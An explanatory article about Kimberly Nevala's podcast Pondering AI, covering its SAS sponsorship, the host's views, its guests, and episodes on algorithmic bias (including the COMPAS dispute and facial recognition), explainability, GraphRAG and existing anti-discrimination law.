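# Notable guests and episodes of Kimberly Nevala's podcast Pondering AI

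## The podcast, its host and its guests

Pondering AI is an interview podcast about how artificial intelligence affects people at work, at home and in public life. Kimberly Nevala, a strategic advisor at the software company SAS, has hosted it since its first episode on 14 April 2021. She usually talks with one guest for between half an hour and an hour. Metacast's *Pondering AI* page lists running times for episodes 47 to 76, from March 2024 to July 2025, which range from 31 minutes to about an hour and average 48 minutes. Two of those thirty episodes had two guests and the rest had one. Occasional episodes depart from this format, such as the year-end programme compiled from the 2025 interviews, to which some guests added predictions for 2026.

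The show now comes out every two weeks, according to Pod Engine's *Pondering AI* page, which showed 105 episodes as of 14 October 2026. There must have been long breaks, since an episode every two weeks for five and a half years would have made more than 140.

Nevala gave the early seasons themes. She opened the first episode, *Power and Peril of AI with Michael Kanaan*, by promising a season on "the imperative for responsible AI". Responsible AI is the effort to build and use AI systems so that they are fair, safe and accountable to the people they affect. She introduced the second season, in *Humanity at Scale with Kate O'Neill*, by describing a future with AI that puts people and the environment first. By the third, in *Designing for Human Experience with Sheryl Cababa*, the theme had loosened to meaningful human experiences and mindful decisions. In the much later *Minding Our Minds with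 Helen and Dave Edwards*, she introduced only the day's topic, staying human, without naming a season.

According to its website, Pondering AI currently explores how the use of AI is "shaping our human experience". This open question suits nearly any guest, whereas the first season started from a conclusion. Guests in 2026 included two staff members of the football club LAFC, a lawyer who writes about legal software, and Maitreya Shah, who discussed prejudice against disabled people, a topic that would have fitted the first season well.

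### What SAS gets out of it

SAS sells analytics and AI software, mostly to companies and governments. It presents the show under its own name, employs the host and, according to Podstatus' *Pondering AI* page, holds the copyright. In a note on its own *Pondering AI* page, SAS attributes all opinions to the people who voice them, not to the company. This frees SAS from answering for what guests say, but the show is still not independent, because a SAS employee asks the questions.

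SAS staff also turn episodes into short essays, published as "Post Ponder" blog posts. Evan Markfield, a content strategist at SAS, drew on four interviews for *Minding humanity in the age of AI* (2025). In one of them, Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who works on employees' rights, recalled a vendor of hiring software arguing that such software did not carry the risks of a self-driving car, since nobody dies from it. Markfield also wrote *Nixed metaphors* (2025), about the habit of describing AI as if it were a person, and his colleague Lindsey Coombs wrote *The inflection point for our lifetime* (2025), about software that acts without supervision. Nevala wrote none of these three posts, so the views in them are not necessarily hers.

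SAS's sponsorship does not stop guests from questioning AI or corporate conduct. Scherer made the case for being content not to use AI at all, and Ravit Dotan, who advises companies on adopting AI, discussed corporate "ethics washing". A subtler effect seems more likely. Nevala is sceptical of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video, and this view does little harm to her employer's interests. SAS made its name in statistical software and benefits when customers remember that older methods exist. In October 2025 Nevala published a post on the blog of SAS (2025) that began with a finding from the company's own survey report: decision-makers trusted generative AI three times as much as traditional machine learning, although the latter is easier to explain mathematically. The post ended by directing readers to the same report. None of this makes her scepticism wrong.

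### What Nevala herself thinks

SAS describes Nevala as a "thought leader and global content advisor". In practice, she speaks, writes and advises customers on analytics and AI. The best record of her opinions is a column she wrote from 2019 to 2024 for the trade publication DBTA about governance, the rules and responsibilities by which an organisation controls its data and software.

Nevala's most distinctive opinion is about the words people use to describe AI. In *The Language of AI Governance*, an April 2024 column in DBTA, she complained that the makers of AI systems "ruthlessly" exploit the human tendency to see a person in a machine by giving products human names and talking of them as colleagues or companions. She recommends clinical language, such as calling what comes out of a chatbot an output, not a reply. She thinks it is unproductive for a team to ask whether it matters that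 a chatbot "hallucinates" until the team has said how many wrong outputs it can tolerate.

The second half of that advice is the stronger, because it replaces a vague worry with something a team can measure. For the first half, that changing "reply" to "output" makes people more objective, she offers no evidence beyond plausibility. Nor does she always keep to the rule. One of her episodes bears the title "LLMs Are Useful Liars", after a phrase of its guest, the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov, and she repeated the phrase in her 2025 post for SAS. A liar knows the truth and means to hide it. By her own account in the same post, a language model generates statistically probable text, which is a different thing. (Her column does allow evocative language in marketing, and perhaps an episode title counts.)

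She held this view well before chatbots became popular. In the first episode, she suggested to Kanaan, who had chaired the US Air Force's work on AI, that people who think a system is conscious soon assume it also has a conscience and intentions of its own, and that things often go wrong when they do.

Nevala also thinks there is no such thing as governing "AI", because the word covers everything from decades-old statistics to image generators, and the risk of an application depends on the technique it uses. In her DBTA column, she wrote that a hospital tool may look dangerous because of where it is used, yet a simple, transparent statistical formula sometimes diagnoses better than an elaborate system that nobody can inspect. She therefore wants people to name the technique, and she considers "Can we use AI to solve this problem?" a nonsensical question. A guest who condemns or praises "AI"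 as a whole can expect her to ask which kind.

She also likes to ask "Why not?" Organisations spend far more time on what a system could do for them than on its limits and harms, so she suggests starting with the case against a system, or giving that case to a separate team. She has made this suggestion since at least September 2021, when she urged readers in *Articles by Kimberly Nevala* to consider why an application might fail, be unwelcome or offend human dignity. Earlier that year she wrote that every algorithm will make mistakes, and that the useful questions are when, under what conditions and how often.

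Nevala openly favours regulation. SiliconANGLE's *Harnessing AI in the workplace* (2024) reported her saying at a SAS conference in April 2024 that "regulation doesn't stifle innovation; regulation stifles harm". SAS had sponsored the segment. The argument is thin, since a badly drawn rule can stifle both, and she moved straight on to choosing the right tool for the job. But the remark does show listeners her starting position when a guest discusses the law.

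### Who comes on

Pondering AI's guest list named 82 people in June 2026, when the show had reached 96 episodes, and about ten newcomers have appeared since.

Many guests are academics. John Danaher, who lectures at the law school in Galway, studies how technology changes moral beliefs, whereas most of his field uses existing morals to judge technology. Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher at the University of Vienna. The economist Simon Johnson appeared in March 2024, months before he shared a Nobel prize. Many guests come from Europe, including scholars from Oslo, Amsterdam, Malmö and Helsinki, which is perhaps surprising for an American company's podcast.

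The guests also include lawyers and policy people. Susie Alegre practises international human rights law. Baroness Kidron, a member of Britain's House of Lords, chairs 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. Other campaigners include Tess Posner, who led the education charity AI for All, and Shalini Kantayya, who directed the documentary *Coded Bias*. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who also teaches at the Rochester Institute of Technology, talked about the myths behind image generators.

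Many guests were company staff, including Lama Nachman, Ilke Demir and Gretchen Stewart of Intel. Phaedra Boinodiris came from IBM, Hiwot Tesfaye from Microsoft and Beena Ammanath from Deloitte, and all three had jobs in AI ethics or responsible AI. The June list includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which build the best-known language models. Many other guests, such as Reid Blackman and Olivia Gambelin, fit no single category because they work as ethics advisers to companies and also write books about ethics.

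By June 2026, two guests had appeared three times. Marisa Tschopp is a psychologist who studies how people relate to AI companions, chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Henrik Skaug Sætra, of the University of Oslo, has two entries on the list, which together show three appearances. Eleven others had appeared twice, including Patrick Hall, who works on the risks of machine learning, Christina Colclough, who advises trade unions, and Erica Thompson, who studies the ethics of mathematical models. Chris Marshall, of the market research firm IDC, and Renée Cummings have returned since then, Cummings for the 100th episode.

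Nobody known mainly for work on AI alignment or catastrophic risk appears on the June list or among the later guests. AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and catastrophic risk research is a neighbouring field that covers dangers such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. This finding is based on names and job titles, so it could miss someone who works on either subject as a sideline. The list may also be incomplete, though probably not by much, because it includes 97 appearances for 96 episodes.

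The topic came up in the first episode, where Kanaan dismissed it. When Nevala asked about bad actors misusing the technology, he told her that evil-minded machines bent on destroying us "aren't the concerns to have", because a machine can be intelligent without being conscious. That is a fair point about consciousness, but it doesn't rule out the risk. Alignment researchers mostly don't expect malice. They worry about a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Such a system needs a purpose but not consciousness, and Kanaan himself defined intelligence as doing something for a purpose and allowed a thermostat one unit of it.

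A post on the SAS blog draws a similar contrast between conscious machines in science fiction and the real problem of people building and governing AI badly. Alignment research fits neither category. The podcast covers discrimination, surveillance and dependence on chatbots at length, but includes little from people who study how humans could lose control of AI systems.

### How much attention it gets

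By November 2026, the *Pondering AI* page listed 107 episodes, but the show had few public ratings. Pod Engine found 27 in October 2026: 19 on Apple's American store, averaging 4.8 out of 5, and eight on Spotify. Chartable's page for the show already listed 19 ratings averaging 4.8 stars in late 2024, when there were about 60 episodes. The show therefore seems to have gained no Apple ratings over about 45 further episodes.

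These numbers suggest a small audience, but they cannot be used to calculate its size because most listeners never rate anything. Press coverage is also scarce, and the SiliconANGLE article about Nevala's conference appearance does not mention the podcast. Neither SAS nor the podcast directories publish audience figures for single episodes, so the most popular ones cannot be identified. An episode of Pondering AI can instead be notable for its guest's standing or for covering topics that other episodes do not.

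### A refused loan

Three terms come up often in the interviews, and one example can explain them all. A woman applies for a loan, the bank's software scores her application, and the bank turns her down.

Suppose first that the software is a simple formula of the sort Nevala recommends. (The numbers are invented.) It starts from 1 point, adds 0.05 for every thousand pounds of income and subtracts 0.1 for every thousand pounds of debt. The applicant earns £40,000 and owes £15,000, so her total is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. A standard curve, the logistic function, converts that total into an 82% chance that she will repay. The bank requires 90%. Anyone who can see the formula can work out that she would have got the loan if she had owed £8,000.

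Now suppose the bank uses a neural network with millions of internal numbers, none of which stands for anything as simple as debt. The network is called a black box because the bank can see the application go in and the refusal come out, but not how one led to the other.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be told, truthfully and usefully, why a system gave a particular result. If a bank customer is told "Your score was too low", that is true but doesn't help her. "You owe too much" would be useful, but it may be false if the bank has only guessed at what happened inside the network.

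Algorithmic bias is a separate matter, in which an automated system gives systematically worse results for some groups than for others. For example, among applicants who would have repaid, the bank might refuse one in ten from one district and three in ten from another. The simple formula could produce that gap as easily as the network could, for instance if people in the second district carry more debt because lenders have long charged them higher interest. The woman could receive a complete and honest explanation of her refusal and still not know that the gap exists. To find it, somebody has to compare the results for many applicants, group by group.

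## Bias: Renée Cummings and Shalini Kantayya

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, made this kind of group-by-group comparison for software that scores criminal defendants. Renée Cummings, a criminologist at the University of Virginia, came to AI through the same kind of software. In the 2021 Pondering AI episode *Humanity in AI with Renée Cummings*, she told Nevala that she had treated people who took addiction therapy instead of a prison sentence. She then trained as a criminologist and began to come across risk assessment tools. These tools score how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend, and in criminal justice the scores inform decisions about sentencing and parole. Cummings wanted to know who had built them and on what data.

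Her main objection is that much of the data comes from "overpolicing already overpoliced communities", so the software perpetuates past policing patterns. In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 100 people who carry illegal drugs. Police patrol the first district twice as heavily, so they catch 40 people there and 20 in the second. Software trained on those arrests will rate the first district twice as risky. If the police chief assigns patrols by these ratings, the first district will again get twice as many, the next year's arrests will again be 40 and 20, and the software will look accurate.

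Shalini Kantayya, the director of *Coded Bias*, made the same point in the June 2021 episode *Beyond Bias in AI with Shalini Kantayya*. She told Nevala that she lives ten minutes from Wall Street and can say that "we don't have crime data. We have arrest data." The argument is strongest for offences that police find by looking for them, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims tend to report wherever the patrols are.

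### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2026, Cummings looked back on her start in AI and mentioned ProPublica's work, which remains the best-known test of a risk assessment tool. The tool was COMPAS, sold by Northpointe. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters got two years of scores through a public records request from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or higher as a prediction of rearrest.

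COMPAS had given one of these higher scores to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 44.9%. The rate for white defendants was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). Among defendants whom police did rearrest, COMPAS had given a low score to 48% of those who were white and 28% of those who were Black.

Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that the company looked instead at how often defendants with higher scores were rearrested. According to ProPublica's own tables, police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants with higher scores and 59% of the white ones, so a higher score meant nearly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Other critics pointed out that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest whatever their race.

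Both sides calculated correctly. Another invented example shows how this can happen, using a simpler tool that only labels people "high risk" or "low risk" and two groups of 100 people. Police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 40 in group B, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 40%. The tool is calibrated because, in both groups, police rearrest 60% of the people it labels high risk and 20% of those it labels low risk. To match the rearrest totals, it must label 75 people high risk in group A and 50 in group B.

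| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 45 | 30 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 30 | 20 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 5 | 10 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 20 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Among people who stay out of trouble, those in group A are nearly twice as likely to get the wrong label as those in group B, even though the label means the same thing in both groups.

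If a court orders the tool's maker to give group B the same error rates as group A, the tool must label 36 of the 60 law-abiding people in group B high risk, along with 36 of the 40 whom police will rearrest. Only half of the people labeled high risk in group B are then rearrested, compared with 60% in group A. A judge would need to know the defendant's group to interpret the label.

Chouldechova gives the general rule:

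FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of people rated high-risk whom police rearrest, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping PPV at the white figure, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants whom police later rearrested.

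Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with any number of levels. They required that scores be calibrated and that people with the same outcome have the same average score in each group. A tool can meet both requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly. The proof also covers human judges, so replacing the software with people would not remove the problem.

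Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that a calibrated score with many levels can sometimes produce equal error rates at one chosen cut-off, and built such a score from the COMPAS data. But by Chouldechova's formula, the people above that cut-off must then have different rearrest rates in the two groups, so any unfairness has moved from the error rates to the rearrest rates.

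So the gap that ProPublica found doesn't by itself show that anyone built COMPAS badly. Northpointe's defence also has a weakness, which Cummings and Kantayya describe. COMPAS predicts arrests, but Chouldechova concedes that the real question is who reoffends. According to FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more readily than white ones, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a tool could be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating the danger that Black defendants pose. Nobody can tell from the Broward records how large that part is.

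The original analysis also contained an error with cut-off dates. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but hardly changed the false positive rates. COMPAS was not very accurate. Given two defendants, it ranked the riskier one higher about 64% of the time by ProPublica's measure, below the 70% that Northpointe had described as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

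In the 2026 interview, Cummings said that such algorithms overestimated the risk posed by "Black and Brown defendants" and by poor white ones. The Broward study supports only part of this. Hispanic defendants there were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score, and the study had no data on income. But Cummings was speaking of many tools, not just COMPAS.

### "The data" and "the mind"

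In the 2021 episode, Nevala asked whether fixing the data is the right way to deal with bias. Cummings said that this is the current approach, but that people must de-bias "the data" and "the mind" together. De-biasing the data is harder than it sounds, because no technique can correct arrest records for unrecorded offences unless somebody first assumes how many there were. If base rates still differ between groups after the data is cleaned, someone also has to choose which errors to accept.

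The second half is vaguer. Cummings recommended "intellectual confrontation", meaning that designers should argue honestly about a product and their own biases before building it. That might catch prejudice, but even an unprejudiced designer would face the same choice between false positives and a consistent label. Her advice to bring in people who don't think like the designers is more useful here, since the people who would bear the false positives may weigh them differently.

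She was less willing to say who had gone wrong. Nevala asked what the AI community was getting right and wrong about intersectionality, the way that disadvantages such as race and sex combine. Cummings answered that she doesn't like to look at things as right or wrong, and spoke instead of "challenges" in a new field. Nevala said "Fair" and then asked for an example, which was a good recovery, because it brought Cummings to facial recognition and wrongful arrests. (Later in the same conversation, Cummings said that people need the courage to admit "we got it wrong". It is hard to do that without the distinction she had turned down.)

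### Faces, job applicants and a teacher

*Coded Bias* also begins with facial recognition. The film follows Joy Buolamwini, whose research with Timnit Gebru made the subject famous. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, while none exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs from some countries might have explained the gap, but Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern in South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the members varied most in skin colour.

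These products guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman, whereas police use facial recognition to find out whose face it is. NIST, the American standards agency, tested identification software in 2019 and found that false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. NIST expected smaller gaps in the most accurate algorithms. Kantayya's general claim therefore stands, and these results support it better than the famous percentages do. She also credited three Black women with finding bias that Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had missed, but *Gender Shades* did not test Amazon, so the claim about Amazon must rest on other work.

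Two more of Kantayya's examples concern jobs. She said Amazon built a hiring tool to make recruitment fairer and trained it on records of whom the company had hired, promoted and kept, but the tool discriminated against anyone it could identify as a woman. She also described the case of Daniel Santos, a Houston teacher who appears in the film. An algorithm rated him a bad teacher, and he challenged the rating. Kantayya said the court overturned it because an employer must give a reason for firing someone. She gave no figures for the Amazon tool and did not name the court.

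From such cases she concluded that only people can create a new kind of future, because algorithms can learn only from the past. This goes too far, because designers choose which part of the past to learn from and what to predict, and they can compare a tool's results across groups before using it. ProPublica tested COMPAS using public records, without access to its code.

### "Who gets to decide?"

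Nevala then asked whether some uses of these systems are so sensitive that fairness is the wrong thing to concentrate on, even if the systems worked perfectly for every skin colour and both sexes.

Kantayya answered "Absolutely" but did not name such a use. She said that she loves technology and hopes her film raises the question "who gets to decide?" Big technology companies were selling facial recognition directly to police, and no elected body had set the terms. She compared this to selling medicines without usage labels, and called AI a "wild, wild West", less regulated than any other part of society.

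Her answer treats the problem as political rather than technical, and I think that's right. But it only partly answers Nevala's case, because an elected council could legitimately decide to point accurate cameras at every protest. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Matthew Guariglia (2025) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, restates the group's blunter position that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". Kantayya made a good argument for that view later, when the conversation had turned to privacy. She described software that guesses from dating profiles whether someone is gay, with 91% accuracy for men by her recollection. Such software becomes more dangerous to the people it classifies as its accuracy improves.

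The "wild West" description also conflicts with her story about Santos. By her account, his right to due process saved him, and that right existed before anyone wrote a law about algorithms.

When asked for signs of progress, Kantayya pointed to June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition business, Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, and Amazon paused its sales to them for a year. (She said the pause would end in "June 2020", but it began that month, so she must have meant 2021.) She credited three conditions: scientists who are free of corporate interests, a public that understands AI, and the mass protests against racism that summer. By her timeline, the research had been public for two years and the film for six months before the companies acted. That suggests the protests were the main cause, or at least that the research would not have been enough without them. She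 gave no evidence that public understanding of AI had improved by then, and Amazon's one-year pause was a modest victory.

Police forces still use facial recognition, and some of the problems now come from how officers interpret its results. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who treated a list of possible matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, when it should only have given them a lead to investigate. In Britain, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 on searches that compare a suspect's image with stored photographs. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and the software was still more likely to wrongly flag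 people from ethnic minorities. The inspectors found that officers had relied on the software too heavily in a small number of cases. Better software would help reduce wrongful flags, but it could make officers more likely to misuse matches, since they check less when they trust a machine more.

### Maitreya Shah on disability

Comparing error rates by group requires a record of who is in each group. The comparison often fails for disabled people, as Maitreya Shah explained in Pondering AI's *Confronting Ableism with Maitreya Shah* (2026). Shah, who is blind, is a lawyer who directs technology policy at the American Association of People with Disabilities. He said that methods for reducing bias by race or sex have worked poorly for disability because disabilities differ so much in kind and degree. In Harvard's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people* (2024), he described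 a paradox in which software trained without data on disabled people may discriminate against them, but adding the data still leaves many of them out because it sorts people into fixed categories.

His best example came from Be My Eyes, an app that describes pictures for blind people. Shah photographed himself to check whether his clothes matched, and his white cane was leaning against a wall in the background. The app told him that the cane indicated he was blind. When he asked what race he was, it answered that race is too complex to judge from a picture. Somebody had evidently trained the model not to infer race, and could have done the same for disability. The guess did no harm, but Shah worries about the same inference being made in decisions on health care or benefits.

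Shah also said that companies use disability as a "shield" when civil rights groups object to surveillance, by replying that disabled people need the product. Nevala asked whether companies are assuming that disabled people are happy to be watched. Shah said that companies do present giving up privacy as a condition of access, and that some disabled people have come to accept this. He rejects that condition, and pointed out that American disability law has long protected what people tell a doctor or an employer.

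He was less careful about exoskeletons, powered frames that help some people walk, which he described as cages for disabled bodies. Some wheelchair users may want one, and the choice is theirs under the rule he gave at the end of the interview, that nobody should decide for disabled people.

### Cummings returns

In the 100th episode of Pondering AI, from 2026, Nevala asked Cummings to grade the world's record on governing AI over the past five years. Cummings gave it an A for people's attitude and aspirations, saying they had persevered with something new and powerful.

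This is a strange grade, since Nevala had asked about results rather than effort, and it seems stranger given what else Cummings said in the interview. She said that AI governance had yet to reach its peak, that the public doesn't know what the many frameworks are, and that specialists meet around the world "to have the same conversations over and over". She added that organisations and whole countries were using AI without any strategy for it. Rather than ask for a second grade, Nevala told Cummings that the answer showed why "I personally adore you", and asked how she balances optimism with honesty.

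Nevala then pressed for detail, asking how traditional governance fails, what concrete steps people should take, and where individuals could gain real power. Cummings mostly answered that more people, especially the young, should join the conversation. She was bleak about individual power, saying the playing field "was taken away from us a long time ago", when people began posting their lives on social media without knowing where the data would go.

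She had changed her mind about who is vulnerable to AI. In earlier years, she said, "vulnerable groups" meant Black, Brown and poor people, whereas now everyone is vulnerable in some way. This view may win a wider audience, and it suits her newer work on children who grow attached to chatbots. But it obscures how unequal the risks were in the studies of bias, where the same IBM product had an error rate of 34.7% for one group and 0.3% for another.

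Nevala's sharpest question in this interview was whether hype about AI, including talk of AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks), had led people to excuse it from the liability they expect of any other product, even though laws already exist. Cummings told her she was "quite correct" and said that AI had been greatly oversold in policing. She then proposed revisiting a 1969 law on toy safety to cover the algorithms that children use, and said that there were no algorithms in the social contract when people made it. Nevala had suggested that the old rules might already apply, as some of the show's other guests argue at length, but Cummings wanted to rewrite them. Neither of them remarked on the difference, and Nevala next asked about the duty of care.

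## Explainability and regulation: Patrick Hall, Miriam Vogel and others

Patrick Hall wants organisations to treat algorithms as ordinary software, whereas Cummings wanted new rules for them. Hall spent four years at SAS, where he and Nevala were colleagues. He then moved to the software company H2O.ai and helped launch one of the first commercial products for explaining machine learning models. By June 2022, when he appeared on Pondering AI in *Keeping Science in Data Science*, he had founded the firm BNH.ai with the lawyer Andrew Burt. The two had seen the same problem from the technical and legal sides. Data scientists would finish a model, someone would ask at the last moment whether it was legal, and a lawyer who barely understood the model would have to stop the project.

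Hall said that big organisations test their important software for years, yet let data scientists deploy models "as fast as possible". He blamed hype for the difference.

### Hall on testing a model

Hall doesn't consider the typical team's approach to be science. In his account, the team takes whatever data it has, feeds it into a black box and checks the predictions against a held-back part of the same data. If the accuracy looks good, the team decides the system works.

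One of Hall's objections is that teams change their hypothesis to suit the results. Suppose a shop installs software to raise sales, sales stay flat, and an analyst then looks through 20 other measures for an improvement. If the software affects none of them, and each independently has a 5% chance of improving by luck, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Hall recommends first writing down a hypothesis about the model's effect in the real world, and then not changing it.

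He also objects to making laboratory accuracy the first goal. Laboratory tests use data held back from training, which has the same faults as the training data, so software trained on arrests from an overpoliced district will pass a test on other arrests from that district. Hall would rather run an A/B test, in which staff handle some cases with the model and some without it, and then compare the results. He ranked safety first, legality second, real-world performance third and laboratory performance fourth. He said safety and legality can differ, as they did when an Uber test car killed someone in 2018 and only the safety driver faced criminal liability.

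Hall had helped to sell explanation software, but he now recommended models that need little explaining. He said that transparent models often perform just as well as black boxes on data that fits in a table, though they may not exist for language or images. His argument that a black box makes a hypothesis impossible to verify is weak, because an A/B test can show that a model works without showing how, just as a drug trial can for a drug. His better reason is that people can inspect a transparent model before it has hurt anyone to see whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, which he called construct validity.

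Hall was most sceptical about AI in social decisions, such as who will make a good employee. He said little evidence shows that machine learning beats simple models, or even biased people, at these decisions, and suggested averaging two variables. He also warned users of such a model to "expect to be right about 20% of the time". Taken literally, that is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. He was probably remembering how much of the variation between people a model explains, not the share of its answers that are right. His general point fits the modest accuracy of COMPAS.

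### A conscious machine

Nevala reminded Hall of his remark that machine learning "learns about data", and added that it doesn't learn about people. Hall agreed, then discussed a Google engineer who had recently become convinced that one of the company's systems was conscious. Nobody could explain to Hall how learning to predict the next word might produce consciousness. He said that without a testable hypothesis, the claim was magic.

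This is a good reason to doubt the engineer's claim, but not to conclude that it is false. There is no agreed explanation of how brain cells produce consciousness either, yet people are conscious. Hall seemed to recognize this, because he said a little later that he wanted to leave the possibility open "just to be objective".

Nevala then raised software that supposedly reads moods from faces and posture, the subject of what she called her "perpetual rant". Hall had worked with NIST on its bias guidance, which treats such software as mostly pseudoscience. He said faces do express emotion, but that expressions vary too much between cultures, and in the same person at different times of day, for a computer to learn them systematically.

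### What GraphRAG explains

Hall's advice to choose a transparent model doesn't help a company that wants to use a language model. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the graph database company Neo4j, offered a partial solution in the August 2024 episode *RAGging on Graphs with Philip Rathle*. He and Nevala had worked together early in their careers.

A language model has no information about a company's private records or events after its training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies this information by looking up relevant material and giving it to the model with the question. The usual method turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Rathle compared it to loading dice, because it makes better answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

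GraphRAG retrieves from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as items with links between them. An invented manufacturer might store these four:

- The pump contains a valve.
- Orrin makes the valve.
- Beck also makes the valve.
- Orrin's factory is in Tarn.

Tarn floods, and a manager asks which products are at risk. The software starts at Tarn and follows the links to Orrin, the valve, the pump and the other supplier. It gives these facts to the language model, which writes the answer. A search for similar passages could easily miss the connection, because the documents about the pump might never mention Tarn.

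The manager can see which facts the model received and check each one. If the model answers that pump production will stop, she can tell from the record that it had the fact about Beck, but not why the answer ignores it. She could delete that fact and ask again. If the answer stayed the same, the fact had probably made no difference. This test would show her only whether the model used the fact, not how.

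Rathle's idea of the "locus of reasoning" addresses part of this problem. When a question has an exact answer, he would have the database work it out and use the language model only to translate the question into a database query and put the result into words. He said this could cut made-up answers "down to potentially zero". But the model might translate the question wrongly, and the database would then give an exact answer to the wrong question. The stored facts may also be wrong, particularly if a language model extracted them from documents, as happens in a free Neo4j tool that Rathle recommended. The tool does let users see the query and the sources behind each answer.

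Nevala interrupted Rathle's account of reasoning to object that language models do not reason. Rathle agreed at once that "LLMs can't reason", and said he had meant only that people use them as if they could. Later he partly retracted this, saying that if something looks like reasoning and he treats it as reasoning, "then it kind of is, maybe". He also said that language models are bad at mathematics, which is no longer true of the best ones. His argument for the database doesn't depend on that claim, because a query gives the same result every time and leaves a record that people can check.

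Neo4j gains when companies decide they need a graph. It promotes the interview on its website as "thought leadership", and *Explainable AI With Knowledge Graphs and RAG*, its advertisement for a webinar, promises that customers will "easily trace sources", "explain retrieval logic" and "avoid hallucinations". The first two claims describe the method fairly, but the third goes too far. A speaker in a transcript published by InfoQ, a site for software developers, recommends GraphRAG only where something can verify the answers. Rathle also exaggerated the contrast with ordinary RAG when he called it "not at all explainable", because it can also list the passages it retrieved.

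Explaining how a model uses its facts requires research on its internal workings. As of late 2026, researchers still cannot fully explain them. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, but nobody can yet rely on them alone.

### Vogel on the laws that already exist

American law sometimes requires an explanation for a decision, whether or not the technology used can provide one. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give a refused applicant specific reasons, and the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that not understanding their own algorithm doesn't excuse them from this. If a lender let a language model decide, a list of the facts given to the model would hardly be enough, because the lender must say why the applicant was refused.

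The example comes from *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?* (Vogel, Chertoff and colleagues, 2024), an article that Miriam Vogel announced in the June 2024 Pondering AI episode *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*. Vogel runs EqualAI, a non-profit that advises companies on governing AI, and at the time she also chaired the committee that advised the White House on AI. She told Nevala it is "just not true" that AI is a lawless Wild West, though too many people think so and Kantayya had described it that way.

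In the interview she mostly meant laws against discrimination. An employer that rejects people because of race or age breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and a service that deaf or blind people cannot use may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The article adds consumer protection, privacy, copyright, contract and negligence law. It also describes a Houston case that matches Kantayya's story about a teacher. The school district dismissed teachers based on a private company's algorithm, which the company kept secret even from the district. In 2017 a federal court accepted that due process entitled the teachers to a chance to check their scores, and the two sides then settled.

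Vogel's argument is easy to apply to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants. According to the federal complaint, its software was programmed to reject older applicants automatically, a simple rule that a spreadsheet could also apply. The argument is harder to apply when software learns a bias that nobody programmed into it.

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, may provide an answer. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, saying that he had applied for as many as 100 jobs through Workday's system since 2018 and got none of them. He alleged that the software screened out applicants by race, age and disability. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims of bias. Sellers (2026) presented the decision as a warning to employers in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

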